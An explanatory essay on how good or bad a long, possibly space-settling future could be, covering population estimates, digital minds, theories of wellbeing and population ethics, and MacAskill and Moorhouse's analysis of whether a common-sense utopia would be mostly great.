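# The value of a vast and strange future: what would make it good and what would make it horrific

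## What the question is and how a future can be judged

The value of the future is a topic in moral philosophy that concerns how good or bad the rest of history would be if civilisation lasts and perhaps spreads beyond Earth. Much writing about human extinction assumes that survival would be good and asks how to secure it. A prior question is whether the things a surviving civilisation creates would be worth having. The answer isn't obvious, because people will go on suffering as well as enjoying themselves, the treatment of farmed animals gives reason to worry about how humans would treat other minds in their power, and most of the beings who ever live may be of kinds that don't exist yet.

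Andreas Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) compares two possible histories that share the actual past. In one, humanity dies out by some date, and in the other it survives. The value of the future is how much better or worse the history with survivors is, counting only what is still to come. Whether human history has been worth it so far is a separate question. The comparison includes every being with moral status, meaning every being whose interests matter for its own sake, whether or not it is human.

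### How large the future could be

Toby Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021) starts with the case in which nobody ever leaves Earth. He uses a million years as a working figure for humanity's lifespan, based on several kinds of evidence, including the one to ten million years that mammal species usually last. He multiplies those ten thousand centuries by 11 billion lives per century, the population that the United Nations projects for 2100, and gets a little over 100 trillion future lives. With eight billion lives per century, roughly today's population, the total is 80 trillion. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so 80 trillion would mean about 800 future people for every past one.

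Both inputs are open to doubt. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) gives humanity just over 200,000 more years if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, which would cut the 80 trillion to 16 trillion. The constant population is even more doubtful. According to the demographic study *Long-term population projections*, if fertility falls below replacement and stays there, four-fifths of all the people who will ever be born have already been born. Newberry still calls his estimate conservative, because early extinction can remove at most the assumed million years, whereas a civilisation that learned to protect itself might last for hundreds of millions of years on Earth alone.

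The numbers grow absurdly once civilisation leaves Earth. Newberry's estimates, as orders of magnitude, are these:

| How far civilisation spreads | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The biological column assumes that people elsewhere would need as much starlight per person as people on Earth do. For the digital column, Newberry assumes that computers turn energy into conscious life about as efficiently as the brain, which uses about 20 watts, and that 1% of the available light powers them. Each row also assumes that the settlement happens and fills up, so these are estimates of capacity rather than forecasts. Still, someone who gives full settlement of the Solar System a one-in-a-million chance should expect 10²¹ future lives from that possibility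 alone.

The last row depends on how many galaxies are within reach. Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach everything now within 16.5 billion light years. That region holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. The expansion of space puts everything beyond that distance permanently out of reach. This estimate assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, and that ships travel at close to the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, or about 20 million galaxies.

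### Who would live there

Some inhabitants of such a future might be enhanced humans, people with longer lives or greater abilities than biology now allows. Others might be emulations (ems), which are working software copies of particular human brains. An emulation is one kind of digital mind, a computer system with subjective experience. AI systems that engineers build or train from scratch would be another kind, if they have experiences. Software also permits populations of exact copies, which share every memory up to the moment of copying, and perhaps merged minds, which combine the memories and purposes of two minds.

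Whether any computer can have experiences is an open question. If none can, then on the common view that moral status requires consciousness, nothing counted in the right-hand column of the table has moral status. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think having preferences could be enough for moral status even without experience. On their view, what the column counts could still have moral status.

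Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why such beings would change how society works as well as its population. Human institutions depend on facts about human bodies that wouldn't hold for software. A person takes nine months to produce a baby and years to produce an adult, whereas a computer with spare capacity can produce another fully grown mind as fast as it can copy a file. Its owner can also delete an old version and start a newer one the same afternoon. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, perhaps millions, and so live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Designers could also edit what it enjoys and wants.

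Together, these can stop ordinary principles from working as intended. If every adult has an equal vote and adults can be manufactured, a rich candidate could create a million supporters. A basic income paid equally to everyone would shrink below what a human needs to eat, because the number of claimants could grow until the money ran out. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with a world in which people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Human societies would surely change their laws on reproduction. They might also make anyone who copies themselves share a single vote with the copies.

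Mogensen describes a world with billions of emulated people, each with a familiar psychology and a virtual body, and no human organisms. Whether this counts as human survival is an open question. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is will care how closely the emulations resemble us, while someone who cares about good values governing the future might accept very alien beings, provided they became alien for good reasons. The nine futures below include both familiar and alien successors, so we shouldn't settle that question by definition.

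### What makes a life go well

Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing, or what makes a life good for the one who lives it. Hedonists hold that only conscious experience counts, with pleasant experiences making a life better and unpleasant ones making it worse. On the preference-satisfaction account, a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also improve a life, beyond the pleasure they bring or the wants they satisfy.

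The choice between these accounts hardly matters for anyone trying to help people today. William MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that money, education and health improve people's lives on all three. Friendship, for example, tends to feel good, and people want it. The accounts also agree because philosophers built them to fit the same everyday intuitions, so they can still diverge in less familiar cases.

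Theories of wellbeing diverge over designed minds because an engineer could separate pleasure, desire and achievement, which are loosely tied together in humans. For example, three digital minds might cost the same to run but live very differently. The first is in unbroken bliss but knows nothing, has no friends and attempts nothing. The second has a single strong wish, that there be at least fourteen stars (the example is Shulman and Bostrom's), and it is already satisfied. The third spends centuries on difficult science among close friends, with little pleasure. A hedonist would fill the galaxy with minds like the first, a simple preference theorist would favour the second, and an objective-list theorist would choose the third and consider the other two a waste of computing power.

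Preference theorists can object that silly wishes don't count. Perhaps a wish counts only if its owner endorses it on reflection, or only if it comes with some feeling. Shulman and Bostrom think a designed mind could meet such conditions. They are surely right about endorsement, because whoever can install a wish can also install the wish to have it. A rule that only *reasonable* preferences count would be harder to satisfy, but then the theory needs an account of which preferences are reasonable, and that begins to look like an objective list.

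A mistake about what makes a life good that does little harm now could later forfeit nearly all the value a civilisation could have created. If the civilisation builds happiness machines and objective-list theorists are right, it loses almost all of that value. If it instead builds rich lives of striving and friendship and hedonism is right, it uses the galaxy's resources to create far less value than it could have.

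### Adding the lives up

People who agree on how good each life is can still disagree about which population is better. A population axiology is a theory of how to rank populations that differ in size and welfare. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* gives the main ones as formulas, where N is the number of individuals and Q is their average welfare. These theories disagree, for example, about whether a small world of 10 billion lives at welfare 100 is better than a crowded world of a trillion lives at welfare 3. A life at welfare zero is neither good nor bad for the one living it.

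| View | Value of a population | Small world | Crowded world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 1,000 billion | 3,000 billion |
| Average | Q | 100 | 3 |
| Critical-level, with the level α set at 5 | N × (Q − α) | 950 billion | −2,000 billion |
| Variable-value, with f(N) = N / (N + 10 billion) | Q × f(N) | 50 | about 3 |

On the total view, a population is as good as the sum of the welfare in it, so a large enough population can make up for low quality of life, even if every life is barely worth living (the Repugnant Conclusion). The average view ignores population size. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its welfare minus some positive level, here 5. That makes the crowded world worse than an empty one, although everyone in it has a life worth living. On variable-value views, extra people add less and less as the population grows, because f rises with N and levels off. These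 views behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones.

Person-affecting views differ from all four. Their holders deny that there is any reason to create happy people for those people's own sake, an attitude the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up as being "neutral about making happy people". The enormous numbers in Newberry's table therefore mostly don't matter to them. Many still object to creating miserable lives, and someone who combines the two attitudes can find a dreadful future very bad without finding a wonderful one very good.

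### Putting a number on a future

It would help to say *how much* better one future is than another. MacAskill does this with a gamble. He gives extinction, where humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, the value 0. He gives a best feasible future the value 1. This means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so it is extraordinarily good without being perfect. For any other future F, find the probability p at which these two prospects are equally good:

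- F for certain;
- a best feasible future with probability p, and extinction with probability 1 − p.

That probability is F's value, v(F) = p.

Suppose F is a future in which ten billion healthy, free people live on Earth for a million years and nobody ever leaves. Someone compares F with a gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. They prefer the gamble when the chance of the best future is 50%, prefer F when it is 10%, and are indifferent at 30%, so for them F is worth 0.3. They can now compare policies. A policy that leads to F with 80% probability, and otherwise to extinction, is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A riskier policy with a 30% chance of a best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is worth 0.30, so it is the better prospect by this person's own judgment.

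Someone who holds the total view would give F a very different number. F contains about 10¹⁴ lives. If the best feasible future filled only the Solar System with biological people, and they lived no better than the people in F, it would contain 10²⁷ lives, and F would be worth a ten-trillionth as much. The number therefore depends on both the future and the moral view used to judge it. Even the best feasible future, which scores 1 on the scale, differs from one view to another. MacAskill calls a view fussy if it counts very few likely futures as even half as good as the best, and easygoing if it counts many.

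A similar comparison gives futures worse than extinction negative values, with no lower limit. Suppose someone judges extinction exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a horrific future H and a 90% chance of a best feasible future. Then 0 = 0.1 × v(H) + 0.9 × 1, so v(H) = −9.

The scale measures which prospect is better, but that needn't settle what anyone should do. A person might hope the gamble comes about and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

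The method also rests on four assumptions, which come from the theory of expected utility, and serious philosophers reject each of them.

Completeness requires that of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Some critical-range theorists reject this, because they replace the single critical level with a band of welfare and hold that adding a life within the band makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. On their view, it may be impossible to assign a number to the value of a vast population of such lives. MacAskill calls completeness a very substantive assumption.

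Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued against it with long chains of outcomes in which each step looks like an improvement but the last outcome looks much worse than the first.

Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. People who give the prevention of extreme suffering absolute priority must deny this, because they hold that no probability of paradise short of certainty makes up for the remaining chance of hell. They therefore can't do the calculation that gave H a value of −9.

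Independence is the assumption that mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. Lara Buchak's theory of risk violates it, because she lets a person give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble as a whole. Someone who does so might prefer F to the gamble while agreeing that the best feasible future is overwhelmingly better than F.

The scale can still be useful despite this. A critic who finds some futures incomparable can still rank many of them, and someone with an absolute priority can still say which futures violate it. But any precise figure for a future's value depends on accepting all four assumptions.

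People also disagree about what it means to call a future good. A moral realist thinks there are facts about which futures are good, regardless of what anyone thinks, so "a good future" means one that is good according to the correct moral view. An anti-realist denies that there are such facts but can still care how things go. MacAskill suggests that an anti-realist read "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Most of the arguments still work on this reading, but it changes what lasting disagreement means. If two people reflect as well as anyone could and still want different futures, a realist concludes that at least one of them is mistaken, whereas an anti-realist can say that each is right by their own standards.

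### How the question arose, and nine futures

Novelists explored the far future before philosophers did. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen successive human species over two billion years, most of them strange by present standards and several of them admirable. Derek Parfit brought the stakes into academic ethics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people would think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was very much greater, since only the war that killed everyone would end a history that might have run for another billion years. His final statement on whether that history would be good was cautious. Mogensen quotes his belief, from the closing pages of *On What Matters*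 (2011), that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) uses the size of the future to argue that utilitarians should put preventing extinction ahead of speeding up technology. Bostrom supposed that each of the 10¹³ stars in the local supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, so every second of delay in settling them would lose on the order of 10¹⁴ possible lives. But the stars will burn for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord later estimated that waiting 50 million years would put only about 1% of the reachable universe out of range, which supports the same conclusion. The argument is strong for anyone who holds the total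 view and expects the settled galaxies to contain good lives. Bostrom granted that a utilitarian who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, because those people might live to enjoy the results. However, Bostrom largely assumed that the settlers would be happy, which is the assumption that most needs examining.

The only way to examine it is to look at particular futures. The nine that follow are concrete enough to say who would live there and how they might have come to exist, and each tests a different part of the framework above. A peaceful and abundant Earth raises the question of whether comfort and freedom are enough, and lives far beyond the human range raise the question of how good a life can get. In the crowded economy of copied minds, the issue is how to weigh the number of lives against their quality. Hedonists would consider a universe of copied bliss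 ideal, while objective-list theorists would consider it horrific. Imagining successors who don't share human values lets us ask whether anything of worth depends on those values. Contented digital workers whom somebody owns are a difficult case for anyone who judges a society by welfare alone. Suffering on an astronomical scale shows how far below zero the value of a future could fall. The last two, a universe that rival groups divide by agreement and a long pause for reflection, are attempts to do well without first knowing which moral view is right.

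## A peaceful and abundant world for everyone

When people imagine a very good future, they often picture the present with its worst problems solved. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such a future, which they call common-sense utopia, in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in the research group Forethought's *Better Futures* series. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures and ways of life. Bargaining has replaced war. Science advances without endangering anyone, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

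Most inhabitants of a common-sense utopia could be recognisable humans, about twelve times as many as are alive today. It could come about without anyone aiming at an ideal. Technology would make everyone rich and well informed, and people would use their wealth and freedom to get most of what they want. Some religious and conservative thinkers would object, because a rich and free society might abandon the faith or traditions that they think make life worthwhile. But on the outlook that Moorhouse and MacAskill call easygoing liberalism, what matters is that people can live the lives they choose. An easygoing liberal would consider common-sense utopia at least a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the value of a best feasible future.

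MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) test this judgment with a gamble in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay. You can have common-sense utopia for certain, or a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few centuries. Their intuition strongly favours the certain utopia, as most people's surely would. But they conclude that this intuition is wrong, and that common-sense utopia may contain only a small part of the value we could achieve.

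### Flaws that nobody would notice

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other practices that now seem monstrous. Often even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong. Many moral outlooks imply that something catastrophic is still happening today. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths from it each year, and people who care about animals can point to factory farms. If even one of these outlooks is right, much of humanity is overlooking an enormous moral failure. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that an abundant society could overlook failures just as large.

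One flaw in common-sense utopia could be that it is too small. Its inhabitants wouldn't miss the people who were never born, and a larger population wouldn't make them any happier, so there would be little pressure to grow. Yet on the total view, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing Solar System. Growth could also make things worse. On a critical-level view, adding a life is good only if its lifetime welfare exceeds a certain level, so a vast population of happy but very short lives could be worse than no population at all. For example, a digital mind that someone creates for a single task and then deletes might enjoy every moment and still fall below that level.

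The treatment of digital minds could also go wrong without anyone suffering. Digital minds owned by people might be content but much worse off than they could have been. If death is bad in itself, routinely switching them off would be a disaster, however pleasant their lives were. Giving them full political rights is also dangerous, because they would soon outnumber human voters. If human values are distinctively important, handing control to minds without those values could lose almost everything worthwhile.

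"Wonderfully happy" also leaves open which theory of wellbeing is correct, and a society that relied on the wrong one could miss most of the value it could have achieved. Its members could even alter their own desires, or their children's, so that mediocre lives completely satisfied them.

The early settlers of space could capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, so a bad rule for dividing them might be permanent. If whoever arrives first keeps everything, a few people could own most of the galaxies. Giving everyone alive at the time an equal share would avoid that, but many owners might waste their shares or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would rather leave most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which other people would consider a colossal waste.

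A broadly free society might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural or disruptive, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. People who had never had those experiences wouldn't know what they were missing. Impatience could do just as much harm. A civilisation that discounts the future by 2% a year gives a benefit a thousand years away only a few billionths of its full weight, so it might quickly use up resources that could have supported far more life if used slowly.

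Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that human psychology leads people to underestimate how much better the world could be. People tend to think their lives would be nearly ideal if they had one more thing, but when they get it, their standards rise. They may judge whole societies the same way.

But a list of possible flaws can't show that eutopia is hard to reach, because each item is a flaw only on some moral views. The easygoing liberal can dismiss several of them, including size. To answer this, Moorhouse and MacAskill need to show that most plausible moral views are demanding in some way. They first use a simple model, then survey the forms a moral view can take.

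### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future because value behaves like a product. In their toy model, a future has N scores, for things like happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the value of the future is

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N.

Suppose a future scores 0.95 on four of five factors and 0.05 on the fifth. Its average score is 0.77, but its value, the product of the scores, is only 0.04. Each score averages one half, so the average value of a future with N factors is (1/2)^N. With five factors, that average is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

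To say how many futures are mostly-great, we need the value of the best feasible one. The essay gives 0.48, but that is the 99.9th percentile, and its own definition uses the 99.99th. The chance that a product of five such scores exceeds x is

P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln x.

This chance is one in ten thousand when x is about 0.64, so that is the best feasible value. A mostly-great future has to pass half of it, 0.32, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.6%. Such a future has to score around 0.8 on all five factors. The correction matters because Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest calling a view fussy if mostly-great futures have less than about a 1% chance on it. With 0.48 as the best feasible value, the chance would be 1.5%, and the model would not count as fussy.

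These figures depend heavily on two assumptions, that the scores are independent and that they multiply. Changing either one gives a very different picture:

| How the five scores behave | Average value, as a share of the best feasible | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 5% | 0.6% |
| Always equal to each other, and multiplied | 17% | 13% |
| Independent and averaged | 55% | 62% |

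The factors are unlikely to be fully independent. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population size too. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse points out that closer correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor on average. However, some factors might conflict. For example, a society that gives people more autonomy may have to let some of them suffer.

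The case for multiplying is strongest on the total view, where value is the number of lives times their average welfare. For people with other views, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the analogy of a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be closer to the median than to the best lives. The analogy works because depression makes it hard to enjoy anything else. It's less clear that a lack of diversity would make the other good things in a society less valuable. In the model, a world of happy, free and identical people scores near zero on diversity and is therefore worth almost nothing. Many people would think such a world had lost something important, but not nearly all of its value.

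The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, which the blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls a major mistake. If one of the five factors is the balance of happiness over suffering, and it can fall anywhere from −1 to 1, the average value of the future drops from 0.03 to zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse chose to focus on making good futures better, so the model's average shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how good the future will be.

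Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the comments on the summary. If there are very many ways to fail, fixing some of them won't help much, because the future will still fail in the others. Going from a ten-billionth of the value of the best future to a billionth is a tenfold improvement that achieves almost nothing. Shulman thinks there is far more to gain in worlds where things tend to go right by themselves, by preventing a disaster such as a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors, but that if there are only five, someone could make a large difference in a world that had already got four of them right.

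The scale stops making sense if there are hundreds of factors. It assigns a value of 1 to the future at the 99.99th percentile. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, which lie beyond that point. In the product model with 200 factors, those futures contain almost all the value. The future at the 99.99th percentile is practically worthless, and the average value across all futures is hundreds of thousands of times higher.

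### When value grows in step with resources

The survey of moral views begins with how the greatest value a civilisation could create depends on its resources, meaning the matter, energy, space and time it controls. On a linear view, twice the resources allow twice the value, at least on very large scales. The total view is the standard example. Linear views are separable, which means the value of what happens in one region doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere.

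It follows that a civilisation has to use most of the reachable universe to create a mostly-great future. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia occupies one star system out of roughly 10²², so even if it used that system perfectly, it would achieve only about 10⁻²² of the possible value.

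To come close to the best possible future, a civilisation that fills the universe must also put its resources to nearly the best use. If value is separable, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement wherever it can. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses are probably far better than almost all others. They cite wealth, city sizes and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, where a few cases far exceed the rest, and reports of extraordinarily intense experiences. Even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the best uses are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, and that they are otherwise equal, should expect the best uses to be about a hundred times better.

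The two requirements multiply, so a civilisation that settles 70% of the reachable universe and uses it 70% as well as possible achieves 49% of the best feasible value, just short of mostly-great.

The need for scale is enough to rule out common-sense utopia on any linear view. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think a surviving civilisation will probably spread widely through space, so many likely futures could be large enough. Their conclusion that *few* likely futures are mostly-great therefore depends mainly on the best uses of resources being far better than the rest. The evidence for that comes mostly from goods that are useful for something else, such as money and medicine, so it gives weaker support to a claim about what is valuable in itself. An objective-list theorist who thinks many kinds of rich life are about equally good per unit of resources could hold a linear view without minding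 much what people do with the galaxies, provided they use them.

### Putting a limit on value

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because common-sense utopia is worth so little on these views. Many people find this absurd, and philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism. Ranking the gamble higher doesn't have to mean that anyone should take it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the ranking itself seems wrong.

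An obvious response is that value is bounded, so no future can be better than some limit. If the limit is low enough, common-sense utopia might already be close to it. Whether this response works depends on what the limit applies to.

The most natural choice is the value of the whole universe, but that makes the view linear for all practical purposes. The universe is far larger than the part we can see, and perhaps infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can add only a sliver to the total, and a curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. Suppose the universe already contains a million units of value, humanity could add at most one more, and the overall value of x units is x/(x + 1,000,000). The second half of humanity's unit would then be worth only one part in two million less than the first half.

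A more general result supports this step. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show that many theories that don't simply add up value behave like theories that do when there is a large enough background population that our choices don't affect. For example, the average view becomes a critical-level view in practice, because adding one person to an enormous population raises the average only if that person is better off than the existing average. They also argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter.

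To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. But such a limit can favor a plan that is worse for the universe. Suppose aliens have contributed either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. A steady plan would have humanity add 5 units in either case, leaving the universe with 5 or 15. A lopsided plan would add 16 units if the aliens contributed 0 and subtract 4 if they contributed 10, leaving the universe with 16 or 6. The lopsided plan is better for the universe, since it turns an even chance of 5 or 15 into an even chance of 6 or 16. But if humanity's contribution can't count for more than 10, the steady plan is worth 5 and the lopsided plan averages only (10 − 4)/2 = 3, so anyone who accepts this limit has to prefer the steady plan, which violates stochastic dominance.

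Suppose we accept that cost. The view still needs a way to combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. Take the function f(x) = x/(1 + x), which rises towards 1 without reaching it. Someone might apply f to the goods and to the bads separately and then subtract, or subtract the bads from the goods first and apply f to what remains. The two methods can rank the same futures differently:

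| | 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 5 units of good, none of bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separately: f(g) − f(b) | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Jointly: f(g − b) | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to add up goods and bads separately, which leads to an extreme result. If one common-sense utopia contains one unit of good, its value is f(1) = 0.5, just enough to be mostly-great. A civilisation might fill all 10²² reachable star systems with good things, except for one part in 10²² of its resources, which goes to something bad. The goods are worth practically 1. The bads amount to one star system's worth, which subtracts 0.5, so the future is only just mostly-great, and any further bads push it below the line. The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent. The exact number of stars isn't important. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005),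 in *A Map of the Universe*, estimate that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which would make the limit one part in 2 × 10²¹.

The same arithmetic gives a reason to doubt that goods and bads should be added separately at all. Suppose a common-sense utopia contains a trillionth as much bad as good. Its value is still almost exactly 0.5. If people build an identical utopia around each of the 10²² reachable stars, the goods are worth practically 1, but the bads now come to ten billion units and are worth practically −1. The total is close to zero, so repeating a wonderful world would destroy nearly all its value. That seems at least as hard to accept as fanaticism. OscarD, a commenter on the summary, adds that it's unclear whether to do the separate sums over moments, lives or galaxies.

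### The views that remain easygoing

The remaining views, which put a fairly low limit on humanity's difference and add goods and bads jointly, are easygoing. With f as before, a civilisation could devote a quarter of the reachable universe to bad things and still come very close to the limit, because the goods would far outweigh them.

But joint adding makes the value of the future sensitive to tiny changes when good and bad nearly cancel out. If a future contained a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of flourishing to offset them, its total value would be zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this scale-tipping, and find it hard to believe that one planetary system could make so much difference.

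If there is no limit on how bad things can get, the worst futures may be far worse than the best are good. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a ratio that Moorhouse and MacAskill use as an illustration. Then a chance of the worst future greater than about one in 10,000 makes extinction better, even if the best feasible future is otherwise certain. So a view on which a great future seemed easy to reach may imply that extinction is preferable. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that extinction would no longer look attractive if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence and would be more likely than us to create something terrible.

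Setting a lower limit on how bad a world can be avoids this but creates another problem. In a world already close to that limit, further suffering hardly counts, so a 50-50 gamble between a vast amount of extra suffering and enough happiness to make up for the existing suffering would be an improvement.

OscarD proposed avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. This is a variable-value view of the kind the economist Yew-Kwang Ng originally suggested, with bad worlds counted in full. One more happy planet among countless others barely changes the average or the number of people, so it can't tip the scale. MacAskill agreed that this solves that problem. But the view still has to apply only to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice. It also gives up separability, and it would probably favour extinction too.

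MacAskill has since developed another bounded view with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), near-copies of an experience add less and less value as they accumulate, while new kinds of good experience keep adding more. Total value has an upper limit, so a very good future for certain is better than a small enough chance of even the most wonderful one. Eutopia would still be hard to reach, since MacAskill expects that getting close to the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, far more variety than a hundred billion humans could supply. The hardest problem for the view is again that in a world that already contains astronomical suffering, more suffering of a similar kind would add almost nothing to the badness.

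An easygoing moral view is therefore possible, but each version found so far has a serious problem. These problems don't show that easygoing views are false, particularly since linear views have their own problem, fanaticism. Someone who is more certain that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal than of any principle about adding up value could reasonably keep that judgment and wait for a better theory.

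### Dividing belief between views

Many people will want to give some credence to several of these views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their belief equally among three views, an unbounded one on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and two bounded ones on which it is worth 0.8. The simplest compromise is to average the three figures, which gives 0.53 and makes common-sense utopia mostly-great.

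But this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. If astronomers discovered that the reachable universe was a billion times larger than they thought, much as they did around the 1920s, the best feasible future would become a billion times better on the unbounded view. If the compromise still fixed the value of that future at 1, every good of a familiar size would be worth a billion times less on the unbounded view, which would then have almost no influence on ordinary choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it absurd that finding more room for good things should make the view on which that room matters most nearly irrelevant. The methods they find more plausible assign higher stakes to the unbounded view, so the compromise becomes fussier.

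Those methods still lead to different choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a bold one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The bold option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the safe option. A method that gives each view the same spread of value across possible outcomes narrowly favours the safe option too. A third, which compares the views in pairs by looking for judgments they share, clearly favours the bold option. Because so much depends on the choice of method, nobody should risk civilisation on any of these calculations yet.

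### Incomparable futures and the "missing mood"

Everything so far assumes that any two futures can be ranked. But a human paradise and a galaxy of strange, brilliant minds might be good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. If so, there may be no fact about what fraction of the best future's value a common-sense utopia achieves. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside, though they note that Erik Carlson has shown that some of them still allow ratios of value. If different kinds of paradise are incomparable, that supports the easygoing view, because a common-sense utopia would then be no worse than many grander futures. Hidden flaws would still matter, though, because a common-sense utopia that wrongs its digital minds is worse than the same utopia without the wrong.

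The numbers can also mislead someone who accepts all the assumptions behind them. In April 2026, Moorhouse pointed out a "missing mood" in the framework while answering questions in an online discussion that Tremlett (2026) introduced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. The joy, freedom and discovery in a future would be real even if it had only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value. That figure makes the future sound barren because it comes from a comparison with something unimaginably larger.

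If common-sense utopia lasted a million years and its people lived for a century each, it would contain 10¹⁵ wonderful lives, ten thousand times as many as there have been people so far. On a linear view, this future could achieve a negligible fraction of the possible value and still be vastly better than anything in history. That fraction matters when people could aim for something greater or might give up common-sense utopia for a chance at it, but not when the only alternative is a continuation of the world as it is now.

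## Lives far better than any human has lived

In a common-sense utopia, people are healthier, freer and happier than people today, but they have much the same kind of minds. Bostrom (2008), in *Letter from Utopia*, imagines changing the minds as well. The narrator is a possible future self, writing to a present-day human in the hope of coming into existence. This being has read every library in the blink of an eye and has experienced human life in slums, palaces and sweatshops. The word "happy" is hopelessly inadequate for what it feels.

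Three changes would make such lives possible. First, people would have to live much longer, by curing disease and ageing and later by moving their minds to something more durable than flesh, because seventy years is too short for a mind to mature. Second, they would have to enlarge their minds. Someone who had never heard music couldn't know what they were missing, and humans may lack the senses for other things just as good. Third, they would have to redesign their emotions so that they feel pleasure in everything they do. The narrator urges the most caution about this change, since every emotion has a function and clumsy editing could do great damage.

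These minds might belong to our descendants, to artificial persons or even to people now alive. Which of these they belong to makes no difference on the total view, but it matters a great deal on a person-affecting view, because the main reason to want such minds would then be the benefit to existing people who became them, as long as they survived the change. Bostrom's narrator compares the change to a baby's growth into an adult, which is also profound and gradual.

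### Concrete and sublime utopias

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the letter in the essay *Actually possible* (2021) and contrasts two ways of imagining utopia. Concrete utopias describe daily life on a human scale, as in novels where everyone holds property in common, or in a friend's plan to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games. Carlsmith thinks these are much too small and familiar. He borrows an example from Bostrom, in which the great apes debate whether to evolve into humans. They might correctly list plenty of bananas among the advantages but miss nearly all the others.

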